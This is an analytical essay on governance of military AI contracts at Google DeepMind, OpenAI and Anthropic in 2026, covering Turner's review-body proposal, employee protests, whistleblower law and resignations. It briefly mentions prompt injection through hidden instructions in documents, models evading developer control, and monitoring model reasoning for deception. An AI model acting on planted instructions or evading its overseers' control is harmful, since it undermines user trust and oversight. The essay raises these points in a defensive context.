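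The board provision also has a flaw. Sending a finding to the board takes the votes of five of the seven members under the first standard and six under the second. If both public sector members have to withdraw from reviewing a profiling contract because of the sales team's conflict of interest, only five members can vote. Read literally, the rule then makes it impossible to send a finding to the board under the second standard. Requiring a share of the members who vote, rather than a fixed number, would fix this.

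### Dependence on one executive

The Chief Scientist appoints every member, can remove a member by giving the others a written explanation, and can override findings. Turner acknowledges in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the design assumes the Chief Scientist will be reasonable for long enough to fill the seats. He had in mind Jeff Dean, who then held the post at Google. Two of the first members' terms end after one year and two more after two, so a Chief Scientist who came under pressure could replace a majority within two years without removing anyone.

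Dean left Google in August 2026. The same month, Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described a reshuffle that left staff wondering whether Demis Hassabis, who had led Google DeepMind, would keep any real influence as its chairman. Turner had planned for departures by having the body's chair take over the power to appoint members and review findings if the Chief Scientist leaves. But the text doesn't make clear whether a new Chief Scientist would get those powers back, and few companies would let a committee's chair keep them permanently.

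His stronger protection is against quiet abolition. Leaders must give AI staff 30 days' notice before they dissolve the body, cut its budget or narrow its access, and if they dissolve it, they must disclose any unresolved findings. DeepMind's history suggests why this matters. Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026) includes a timeline by DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch that lists an independent ethics board, reportedly a condition of the company's 2014 sale to Google. The board held one informal meeting in 2015 before the company effectively abandoned it, according to the timeline.

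### Secrecy and weak deterrence

The company lawyer attends every meeting so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice out of court, will cover the discussions. Turner presents this as a benefit to the company. He cites a $42 million verdict against CACI, a contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2026. A company accused of similar complicity could reveal its reviews to show that it had been careful, but a plaintiff could not force it to reveal them.

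This answers the worry that written objections will become evidence against the company, but it seems to overstate the protection that legal privilege offers. American courts generally protect requests for legal advice, not every business discussion that a lawyer attends, and a company that discloses the flattering part of a record may have to disclose the rest. If an overridden finding did come out, it would be damaging evidence because it would show that the chief executive knew about the problem. If the privilege holds, the families of people killed in a strike might never learn that the company's own experts had objected to the system behind it.

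For classified work, Turner treats the cleared members' unclassified summaries as company property that the government cannot classify. The government may disagree, because a sentence such as "officers have four minutes per target" reveals how fast a command plans to strike. Turner promises outside lawyers to members the government threatens, and suspends their duty to report if those lawyers confirm a real legal risk.

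Even inside the company, a count of overrides may not worry anyone much, since executives who have already decided to accept a controversial contract can probably tolerate a "1" in an internal report. Hassabis made a broader objection in remarks about DeepMind's earlier attempts to secure independent governance from Google. He doubted that an independent board would act well "when it came to the crunch", and thought that people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. He preferred to build trust with Google's leaders and take part in their decisions.

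Turner answers the first objection well. He agrees that a board might fail, but replies that an executive faces the same pressure with no transparency and worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with colleagues. He answers the second objection by letting the body judge each use in context. The body could also retire a standard once Congress passes an equally strong law, if the Chief Scientist and five members agree.

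Readers of *Why I left Google DeepMind* disagreed about whether Turner's proposal counts as governance. One called it a petition and saw it as a reason to invest in enforceable laws. Another replied that its policies, once adopted, would enforce principles DeepMind had already announced. Both are right, because the framework is only a request until a company adopts it, and afterwards it binds leaders only as far as they are unwilling to be seen abandoning it. A third reader suspected that the government can press executives privately, leaving them without the freedom Turner wanted them to use. If so, the override count would measure outside pressure as much as the leaders' own choices, though staff might still want to know it.

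### Whether the Pentagon would accept the terms

The US government almost certainly would not have accepted Turner's terms in 2026. Turner refuses "all lawful use" as a standard. If a customer insists on the phrase, he wants to see the legal memoranda behind each intended use and have a neutral auditor check compliance. The Pentagon's January memorandum required the phrase, and the White House later forbade vendors to disable important systems without the government's approval, which conflicts with Turner's 72-hour suspension. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that government contracts often require the company to retain no data, which would conflict with Turner's monitoring. It also says that companies are poorly placed to police these customers.

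*Aligning Anthropic*, an essay on the earlier dispute, argues that the military needs unambiguous lines, which piecemeal exemptions can't provide. Anthropic reportedly offered to exempt missile defence from its limits, but anyone could think of a dozen more scenarios that would need exemptions too. Turner wrote his missile-defence exemption in advance, which partly answers this criticism. His test for human control is more open to it, because a commander could not know before the review whether six minutes per target would be enough. Publishing a few decided examples would make the answer easier to predict without setting a fixed time per target.

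Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He replies that Google could then have walked away, and that if it had shown its independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is possible, but it means the framework's main use in 2026 would be to help a company decide when to refuse a deal. A company that isn't prepared to lose the customer would get little from it.

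One reader suggested signing whatever the government wants and then complying badly on purpose. Turner thought this was often a clever tactic but that Google couldn't use it, because its contract gives it no veto and requires it to adjust its safety settings on request. The tactic would also be hard to combine with a review body, which needs honest records of what the company is doing.

### Advice or a veto

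Microsoft has a well-documented internal process for reviewing what it calls sensitive uses of AI. The company supported more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the cases. A council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, oversees the wider responsible AI programme. The programme's leaders also report to a board committee.

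The reviews can affect products. In a review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, the reviewers identified hidden malicious instructions in documents and web pages as a major risk. The product team then tested for these attacks and made the agent ask the user before sending or changing anything they had not already authorised. This was a much easier case than a targeting contract, because the safeguard cost Microsoft little and no customer was demanding its removal.

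Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many uses it refused in the latest year, or whether the reviewers can stop one over an executive's objection. The figure of 450 shows that the process is heavily used, but Turner's override count would be more informative, though only to employees.

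A review body with a real veto needs authority that the people it restrains can't easily withdraw. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes such a body for a single large project to build very advanced AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. The chief executive of an ordinary company could give reviewers a similar power but could also revoke it.

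In the invented case, a veto would have stopped the contract on day 17, and the command would have had to find more officers or another supplier. But a veto would also give leaders a much stronger motive to appoint compliant members or to define contracts so that they never reach the body. Members might also hesitate to block a $200 million deal over a doubt that they would willingly put in an advisory finding. Turner's choice of an advisory body therefore has some merit beyond being easier to get adopted.

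His body has one real veto. Nobody may remove or weaken the software that monitors customers without its approval, because every other check depends on that software. This veto suits researchers, who know more about monitoring than about military policy. Resignations can also act as a temporary veto. If membership falls below four, all new contracts that need review before signing must wait until the Chief Scientist appoints replacements, which should take no more than 30 days. Four members who resigned together could therefore freeze every new targeting and profiling deal for several weeks, and could tell all AI staff in general terms why they left.

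A less drastic arrangement would let five votes suspend a contract until the board of directors, as well as the chief executive, approved it. Under Turner's text, the directors in the hypothetical case receive the finding more than three weeks after the company signs the contract. This change would require them to decide before the command received the model.

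## Objecting inside the company when advice is not followed

Google never adopted Turner's review body, and no other frontier lab appears to have one like it. A reviewer whose advice is not followed therefore has to choose her own next step. She should first check whether anyone ignored her. A decision-maker who read her objection, answered it and disagreed has done all that an advisory process requires, and repeating the objection will probably just annoy people. She has a better reason to take it further if nobody replied, if the reply rests on a factual mistake, or if the decision crosses a red line the company has announced.

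### Six ways to object

| Step | What it can achieve | What it costs | Signs that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | Asks a named person to answer a specific point, and leaves a record | A few hours and a little goodwill | The reply thanks her but doesn't address the point. |
| Escalation to senior policy staff | Reaches people who can change the text | Weeks of waiting, and perhaps her manager's trust | They refer her to junior colleagues, or ask for updates but won't name a date. |
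| Appeal to an influential executive | Can change the outcome quickly if he is willing to bargain | A favour she may get only once | He sympathises but won't say what he will do. |
| Collective letter | Shows leaders how many people object, and shows each objector that she isn't alone | Signers expose themselves, and the letter may leak | The signatures grow, but leaders say nothing about the contract. |
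| Court brief | Puts expert opinion before a judge and the public | Signers' names become public, and there has to be a lawsuit | The company signs a similar deal anyway. |
| Protected disclosure (a report that the law shields from retaliation) | Can start an official investigation | Stress, legal fees, and a narrow choice of subjects and recipients | The agency replies that the matter is outside its powers. |

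Objecting is riskier for some researchers than for others. A researcher on a work visa who loses her job may also have to leave the country, whereas a famous scientist could find another job within a week.

A deadline makes it easier to tell when an objection has stalled. For example, a reviewer might write, "On 3 March I advised against clause 4, because it lets the customer switch off the targeting filter. I have had no reply. Please tell me by 10 March whether the company accepts this risk, and who decided." The reviewer should also ask when the company plans to sign the contract. If it might sign on 8 March, a deadline of 10 March would be too late.

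### Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner tried most of these steps between February and April 2026. This is his account, mainly from *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He leaves out most of what people told him privately and warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of those conversations. Journalists have reported on the petition, the court brief and the final letter, but he is the only source for his dealings with executives.

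Turner began with a different complaint. After officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead in January, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. He doubted that even a hundred resignations by ordinary research engineers would persuade Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but thought that a few people who were very hard to replace might.

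On February 9 Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini project, who had publicly criticised the immigration agency ICE. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner in March.

Turner says he relied mainly on one person because a group would be easier to break up. If several senior employees threatened to leave together, Pichai would only have to win over some of them, perhaps with a $15 million bonus, and the others might lose their nerve. His reasoning is sound if the threat works only when everyone holds firm, since five people who each have an 80% chance of holding firm will all do so about a third of the time. But a plan that depends on one person fails completely if he says no, while a group of five can lose two members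 and still have three.

By late February the Pentagon had given Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner now aimed to stop Google from accepting "all lawful use". He was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said on stage that the association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. According to Turner, the poll never took place, and one of the reasons he heard was that Anthropic had already made its own statement.

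On February 26 Turner posted a call to "stand strong with Anthropic" in a DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He contacted them privately, and within a day or two he and a few friends had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* puts the number at over 100, which may be an earlier count. Turner now regrets that the petition asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans. He had copied Anthropic's limit, and thinks he conceded too much before negotiations began.

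More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders offer a court their views on a case, on March 9, within hours of Anthropic suing the government, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind and asked Dean to sign. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, but Google didn't file one, although Microsoft did.

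The brief may have had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes a March 18 New York Times report in which an unnamed former official said the Google signatures had added to officials' worries that the company might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018. He takes this as evidence that he made the Pentagon more hesitant, and he may be right. But a customer who fears that a supplier will back out can also ask for firmer guarantees. Google's final contract reportedly denies the company any veto over lawful operations. Such a customer would want a term like that, although nobody has shown that the brief led to it.

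Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry because Google's leaders would not accept the Pentagon's terms. He wrote a memo predicting that they would. He pointed out that Google held many government contracts, faced antitrust cases brought by the same government, and had given in before when less was at stake. As far as he can tell, the memo persuaded none of them.

At the lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean head the review body Turner had designed. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner won't describe the rest of the conversation. The contract contains no binding limits, so Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. This is fairly weak evidence, since Dean could have made the threat and been refused.

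On April 1, Turner sent his proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer. When he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him a response would take months. He returned to the senior staff, and one asked him to come back with updates. He then asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He got no reply. Turner writes in a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, that the junior staff carried out an initial review. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason for the silence.

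By mid-April, Turner had seen every sign of a stalled escalation. Junior staff were estimating months when Google could sign any day, and it signed 26 days after his message to Hassabis. He doesn't describe going back to Hassabis to say that the evaluation he had asked for had not happened. One short message might have changed nothing, but Hassabis could no longer have assumed that somebody was dealing with it.

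As a last step, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, Bloomberg reported, the same day the employees sent their letter. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

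### Google's defence of the contract

Google does not appear to have replied to Turner's essays or said what its policy staff thought of his proposal, but it did defend the contract to employees. The day after the signing, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told them in a memo that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He agreed that AI tools are not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In support of the deal, he argued that Google's approach was in line with that of other major labs and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems.

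Neither argument answers the employees' main objection, that Google could not enforce the limits Walker had just endorsed. The comparison with other labs is also a weak defence, because each lab can point to the others. The open-source argument is better, because it suggests that refusing would have denied the military rather little. But the Pentagon presumably wanted Gemini because it was better than the free models for at least some jobs.

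Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning that its software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Ordinarily, the developer can check those requests. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside an isolated government network, where it can't see the requests. If so, the managers' statement is accurate, but API access doesn't let Google monitor how the Pentagon uses the model.

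Many employees were as upset about the secrecy as about the terms. According to Transformer, the closest thing to an announcement on the day of the signing was a note in an ordinary internal newsletter. The note supported an emerging "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a deal. A DeepMind researcher told the same outlet that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google wouldn't give in. This matches Turner's account, but the unnamed researcher could be Turner. The Financial Times reported that opponents of the deal then narrowed their demands to more transparency and better oversight of military uses. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how one engineer, Sofia Liguori, protested alone by taking sick leave and holiday from the day after the announcement.

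Turner made one argument that did not depend on the number of signatures. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and Google DeepMind itself had signed a pledge not to help build or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support such work by others. He thinks that someone who signed the pledge and stays after such a deal should explain how staying fits the pledge, or say that he no longer holds to it. A signer could reply that selling a general-purpose model without a ban on such weapons is different from supporting them. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is persuasive about a company that agreed not to look, but less so about a scientist who may have opposed the terms. Even so, an objection based on a leader's own promise is harder to dismiss than one based on the objector's values, and a reviewer should look for such promises before she writes.

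### Why the 2018 protest succeeded

Google employees had won a similar dispute eight years earlier, over Project Maven. By April 2018, thousands of them had signed a petition asking Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against building warfare technology (quoted in *How Google Could Help End War*, Scientific American). Fortune (2018) reported that some employees left a Google town hall still worried about a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. By early June, the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, had told staff that Google would not renew Maven, according to *Employees force Google to give up Pentagon deal* (Saha, 2018). Google published its AI principles that month and later withdrew from the bidding for the cloud contract.

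The protest changed Google's behaviour much more than the Pentagon's. Palantir and other contractors took over Maven, and by 2026 its targeting platform was running Claude.

The Maven protesters objected to one project with a known purpose, and Google could meet their demand by letting a contract run out. The signers of the 2026 letter wanted Google to refuse a whole category of work that it was about to accept. Greene's announcement came about two months after the Maven petition was published, but the 2026 letter arrived only on the day of the signing. The February petition to Dean came early enough, but it was private, and Dean could not make the decision alone.

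Fewer people signed, too. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed, or about one in 20 of the roughly 85,000 staff at Google's parent company, Alphabet. By 2026 Alphabet had roughly 190,000 staff, so 600 signatures came from about one in 300. A DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that the letter had reached around a thousand signatures by early May, and that many employees had never heard of the deal because Google had never clearly told them about it.

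Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hope AI will replace some of their engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Those protests included sit-ins at Google's offices and were more disruptive than a letter, but people deciding whether to sign one in 2026 would have remembered the firings.

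The consequences of refusing had probably changed the most. In 2018 Google risked one contract and some criticism from politicians. In 2026 it had just seen the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping two limits, while OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The restrictions on organising can't be the whole explanation, since Turner and his friends still collected 250 signatures in about two days.

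### OpenAI staff and the March amendment

More came of the criticism from OpenAI's employees, although it is hard to know how much of the result was due to them. By February 27, more than 500 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic, according to a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. The same day, OpenAI signed its own classified deal. Sam Altman had presented the terms to employees at an all-hands meeting, and some criticised the deal after OpenAI published part of the wording.

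The researchers who spoke in public took different sides. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, defended the deal's cloud-only limit and safety stack on his blog, Windows on Theory. His colleague Noam Brown called for researchers to have a voice in policy, which could mean anything from a place at a listening session to a vote on contracts. OpenAI held listening sessions before it published its national security principles in July, but it has not said whether Brown's call had anything to do with them.

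On March 2, two days after publishing the first clauses, OpenAI announced its amendment. Nolan reports that Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". According to press reports, he also held another all-hands in early March, where he told employees that operational decisions belong to the government. OpenAI was therefore willing to revise the contract's wording, but not to reconsider who decides how the military uses the model.

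Over the same weekend, OpenAI employees objected and at least one senior person resigned, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and lawyers and digital rights groups criticized the published clauses in detail. The order of events can't show which of these pressures mattered most.

The content of the amendment is slightly more informative. The open letter covered both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI announced new wording only on surveillance. That wording addressed the gap on purchased data that outside lawyers had identified. This suggests that critics with a specific legal point influenced the text, regardless of who made the change urgent, although some employees may have made the same point privately.

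Hundreds of employees objected at both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI also faced a consumer boycott and heavy public scrutiny, and it changed its contract within days. Google's deal drew much less attention, and Google has not announced any change to its terms. This would fit customers and the public having more influence than staff, but there are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. ChatGPT is OpenAI's main business, so a boycott is more dangerous to OpenAI than to Google. By late April, contracts for all lawful uses had become more normal. The Pentagon also had a reason to accommodate OpenAI in March, because it had just cut off Anthropic.

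Staff pressure probably had some effect. Altman admitted in an internal memo that OpenAI had rushed the deal, which suggests he thought he had to win his employees back. Executives looking for a quick fix over a weekend will probably use whatever competent wording is available, so a reviewer should have hers ready before the public criticism starts.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making certain reports to certain recipients, mostly reports about illegal acts or serious dangers. They do not give employees a general right to oppose decisions they consider immoral.

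SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main frontier AI safety law in California, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters. Its whistleblower section covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include a geopolitics researcher who comments on contracts.

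A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act does not list journalists as recipients. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has violated the act.

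The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. There has to be a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
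- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so this part of SB 53 does not protect a reviewer who objects to a lawful airstrike, however many people might die. If an analyst asks a model to rank forty buildings and the strike that follows is legal, the reviewer's objection is legally an ordinary disagreement at work. She might be covered if she reasonably believed that the use was illegal and met the rest of the definition. But the government's lawyers will usually have approved the use already, and she may not be allowed to read their reasons.

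The second ground may be more useful to her. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about those risks. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will monitor a model for signs of deception, then installs the model on a classified network where nobody does. A covered employee could report the broken promise even if the military used the model lawfully. Turner raises a similar worry about Google. He thinks any credible safety case for its models would rely on monitoring their written reasoning, and he doubts that trained people will do this on a military network. A lawyer would need to check whether the framework contains such a promise and whether the federal contract affects it.

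Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They have to give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. Turner's proposal probably would not have qualified, because it was about which military uses Google should accept. If it had, policy staff could not have left his messages unanswered.

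Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of any state or federal law. A federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report illegality, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a contract. They can report to members of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others. That law has an exception for work with intelligence agencies. It also refers to contracts and grants, so it is unclear whether it covers OpenAI's "other transaction agreement".

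Google DeepMind is based in London, where British law is broader in one respect. It can protect a worker who reports a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger is abroad, as long as she reasonably believes that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. Reports to the employer are the easiest to protect. It is hard to predict whether a tribunal would protect a worker who reported a danger to people in the path of a lawful airstrike.

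The law treats signing a petition differently from whistleblowing. American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it usually excludes managers and may not cover a protest about who the company sells to.

None of these laws lets a reviewer give classified material to a reporter, and doing so can be a crime. She can usually describe her concern without the classified details, for example by writing that nobody has tested the model on the task the contract describes. She should talk to her own lawyer before sending even that outside the company, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

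## Deciding whether to stay or leave

An employee whose objections have failed can keep working as before, refuse an assignment, or resign. Almost everyone who objected to the Pentagon contracts stayed. More than 600 Google employees signed the April letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. When Alex Turner published *Why I left Google DeepMind* in the summer of 2026, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. By August, multiple employees had said publicly that they resigned because of it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

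Four people who left OpenAI or Google after the 2026 contracts have explained themselves in some detail:

| Person | Job | Departure | Main objection | What they tried first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Led hardware and robotics at OpenAI | March 2026 | OpenAI rushed the decision | Not publicly known |
| Alex Turner | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | The contract had no binding limits | A petition, a court brief, a written counterproposal and the April letter |
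| René Mayrhofer | Android security leader, Google | Gave notice in June 2026 | He won't work for militaries that wage offensive war | Not publicly known |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Military contracts with the US and Israel | Speaking to the press, then stopping work |

None of the four appears to have reviewed the contract they left over. Sarah Shoker did comment on OpenAI's military rules, and she left in June 2025, but she doesn't say why in her essay, and her criticism of the rules doesn't establish a reason.

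### What would have kept them

A company can answer some of these objections, including Turner's, without giving up military work. He began to think about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, but he believes he would have stayed a few more months if it hadn't. His proposal would have let Google sell the Pentagon a lot, including missile defence and logistics, so he might have stayed if the contract had included enforceable limits.

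Kalinowski objected mainly to how OpenAI made its decision. She resigned on March 7, eight days after the company signed its classified contract. In public posts, she wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. She called this a governance concern first and foremost, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. Someone with this objection might accept the same contract after a proper review. Sam Altman had by then admitted to rushing the announcement, so they may have disagreed less about the facts than about how serious they were.

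No wording would have satisfied Mayrhofer, who wrote "I am a pacifist" in a farewell note quoted in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He said he won't personally work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, though he regards strictly defensive action as somewhat different. According to Business Today (2026), he told colleagues that the Pentagon deal had made his departure "unavoidable". He also accused Google's management of quietly abandoning its goal of becoming carbon-neutral, and of making such decisions at the top without any debate inside the company. More debate would presumably have pleased him, but as a pacifist he could still have had to leave if he lost it.

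Liguori's objection grew over several years. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently, and began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Before she resigned, she told Bloomberg that the company responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By October her objection went well beyond the military. In the resignation letter quoted by Biddle, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy AI agents would "definitely be a net evil". Cancelling the Pentagon contract in October might not have brought her back.

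### Leaving in order to speak or publish

Some researchers have left AI companies to speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could voice his concerns about AI's threat to society, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. Turner writes that Hinton criticised Google in 2025 for reversing its position on military AI.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for highly capable AI, gave a fuller explanation when he left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's own, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about a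 company while working for it. He felt he had done much of what he set out to do there. He did not name a military contract as a reason, although OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use that January.

Working conditions can also push researchers to change labs. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He had joined Google Brain because it let him do research in an open environment, and he wrote that much had changed since, above all Brain's merger into DeepMind.

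Restrictions on what employees can say publicly vary by workplace and by person. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the Pentagon contract's limits "meaningless weasel words" in a public post the week Google signed it. According to Transformer, he also wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. He still worked there when Turner published his essay. Kirsch was criticising terms that journalists had already reported, but an employee who had read the classified contract could not have done the same.

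### Resignations over wider safety failings

In the autumn of 2026, other resignations drew more attention than any of those over military contracts. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

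Coxon and Robinson criticised how the labs build AI, so a stricter government contract wouldn't have met their objections. Coxon resigned from the one large lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Biddle presents Liguori as someone who left over what her employer was already doing, unlike those who fear that AI may one day turn against humanity. But in her letter Liguori also objected to the race to deploy AI agents, which makes the contrast a little less clear.

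Most people who left Google DeepMind in 2026 probably had more ordinary reasons. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), employees said that rivals were poaching staff aggressively, many engineers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, and 60-hour weeks were burning people out. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that many researchers were frustrated by limited access to Google's own AI chips, which Google was selling to competitors.

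Jeff Dean's exit in August should not be counted as a protest either. He left after 27 years to start a company with several colleagues, and Google will invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner had argued that Dean's 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons obliged him to leave, and later welcomed his exit as keeping that pledge. But Turner acknowledged that no public information links the exit to the Pentagon deal.

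### The case for staying

The best argument for staying is that the next decision may be easier to influence than the last one. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest in February followed an internal ethics review, and if the reviewers stopped that project, they could do so only because they still worked there. Turner accepts that Google's review process seems to have real power, at least sometimes.

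How much an employee adds by staying depends on who would replace her. Suppose a reviewer comments on 20 contracts a year and gets two of them tightened. If her successor would get one tightened, she adds one better contract a year by staying. If the company would leave the post empty, or give it to someone from sales, she adds two. She has to weigh this against the contracts that look more respectable because she reviewed them, since the company can truthfully tell its staff that a safety researcher looked at all 20.

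Staying also preserves access. An employee can test an unreleased model, read a draft clause, or notice that a monitoring tool has stopped working, but she can't do any of this after she leaves. The loss is greater for classified work, because only a few people at each lab have clearances and a replacement may take months to get one. Turner wants models' written reasoning to be checked on military networks, and the people best able to arrange this are researchers who know how such checks work and are willing to help the military run them.

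The fear that less careful people will take over is harder to assess, because people can use it to justify almost anything. It is more convincing when the employee can name the likely successor and describe what that person would do differently. There is better evidence in this case for the fear that a less careful company will take over, since xAI and OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" before Google did. But that is a reason for a company to sign a contract, not for an engineer to stay, because an engineer who leaves Google does not hand the contract to xAI.

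### Hassabis and Turner on insiders' influence

Demis Hassabis has made the best-known case for working with governments from inside an AI lab. He sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on a promise that its technology would never be used for military purposes, signed the 2018 pledge, and led Google DeepMind until August 2026. In February 2025 he co-wrote the post announcing that Google was dropping its bans on weapons and surveillance. According to Turner, he argues that Google needs to work with Western democracies so that democratic values prevail as AI grows more powerful. He has told employees that the company's principles haven't changed and that it takes on work whose benefits substantially outweigh the harms. He also values having a say in Google's decisions about this work.

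Turner replies that having a seat at the table produced nothing. The classified deal was probably the clearest test Google's AI researchers will ever face, and the contract has no binding terms on surveillance or weapons. He also thinks the argument about democracies presents a false choice, because Google could have supported the uses it approved of and refused the rest. He asks how anyone can weigh benefits against harms if the company has agreed not to find out what the customer does.

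His last point seems the strongest. Under a contract that allows all lawful uses, the company makes one judgment at the start and nothing comes to the reviewers after that, so a reviewer who stays to influence later decisions will have none to influence.

The lack of a binding term in this contract is weaker evidence than Turner suggests. It shows that insiders failed to get one just after the government had punished Anthropic for insisting on two, but it can't show what they prevented in this deal or others. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine.

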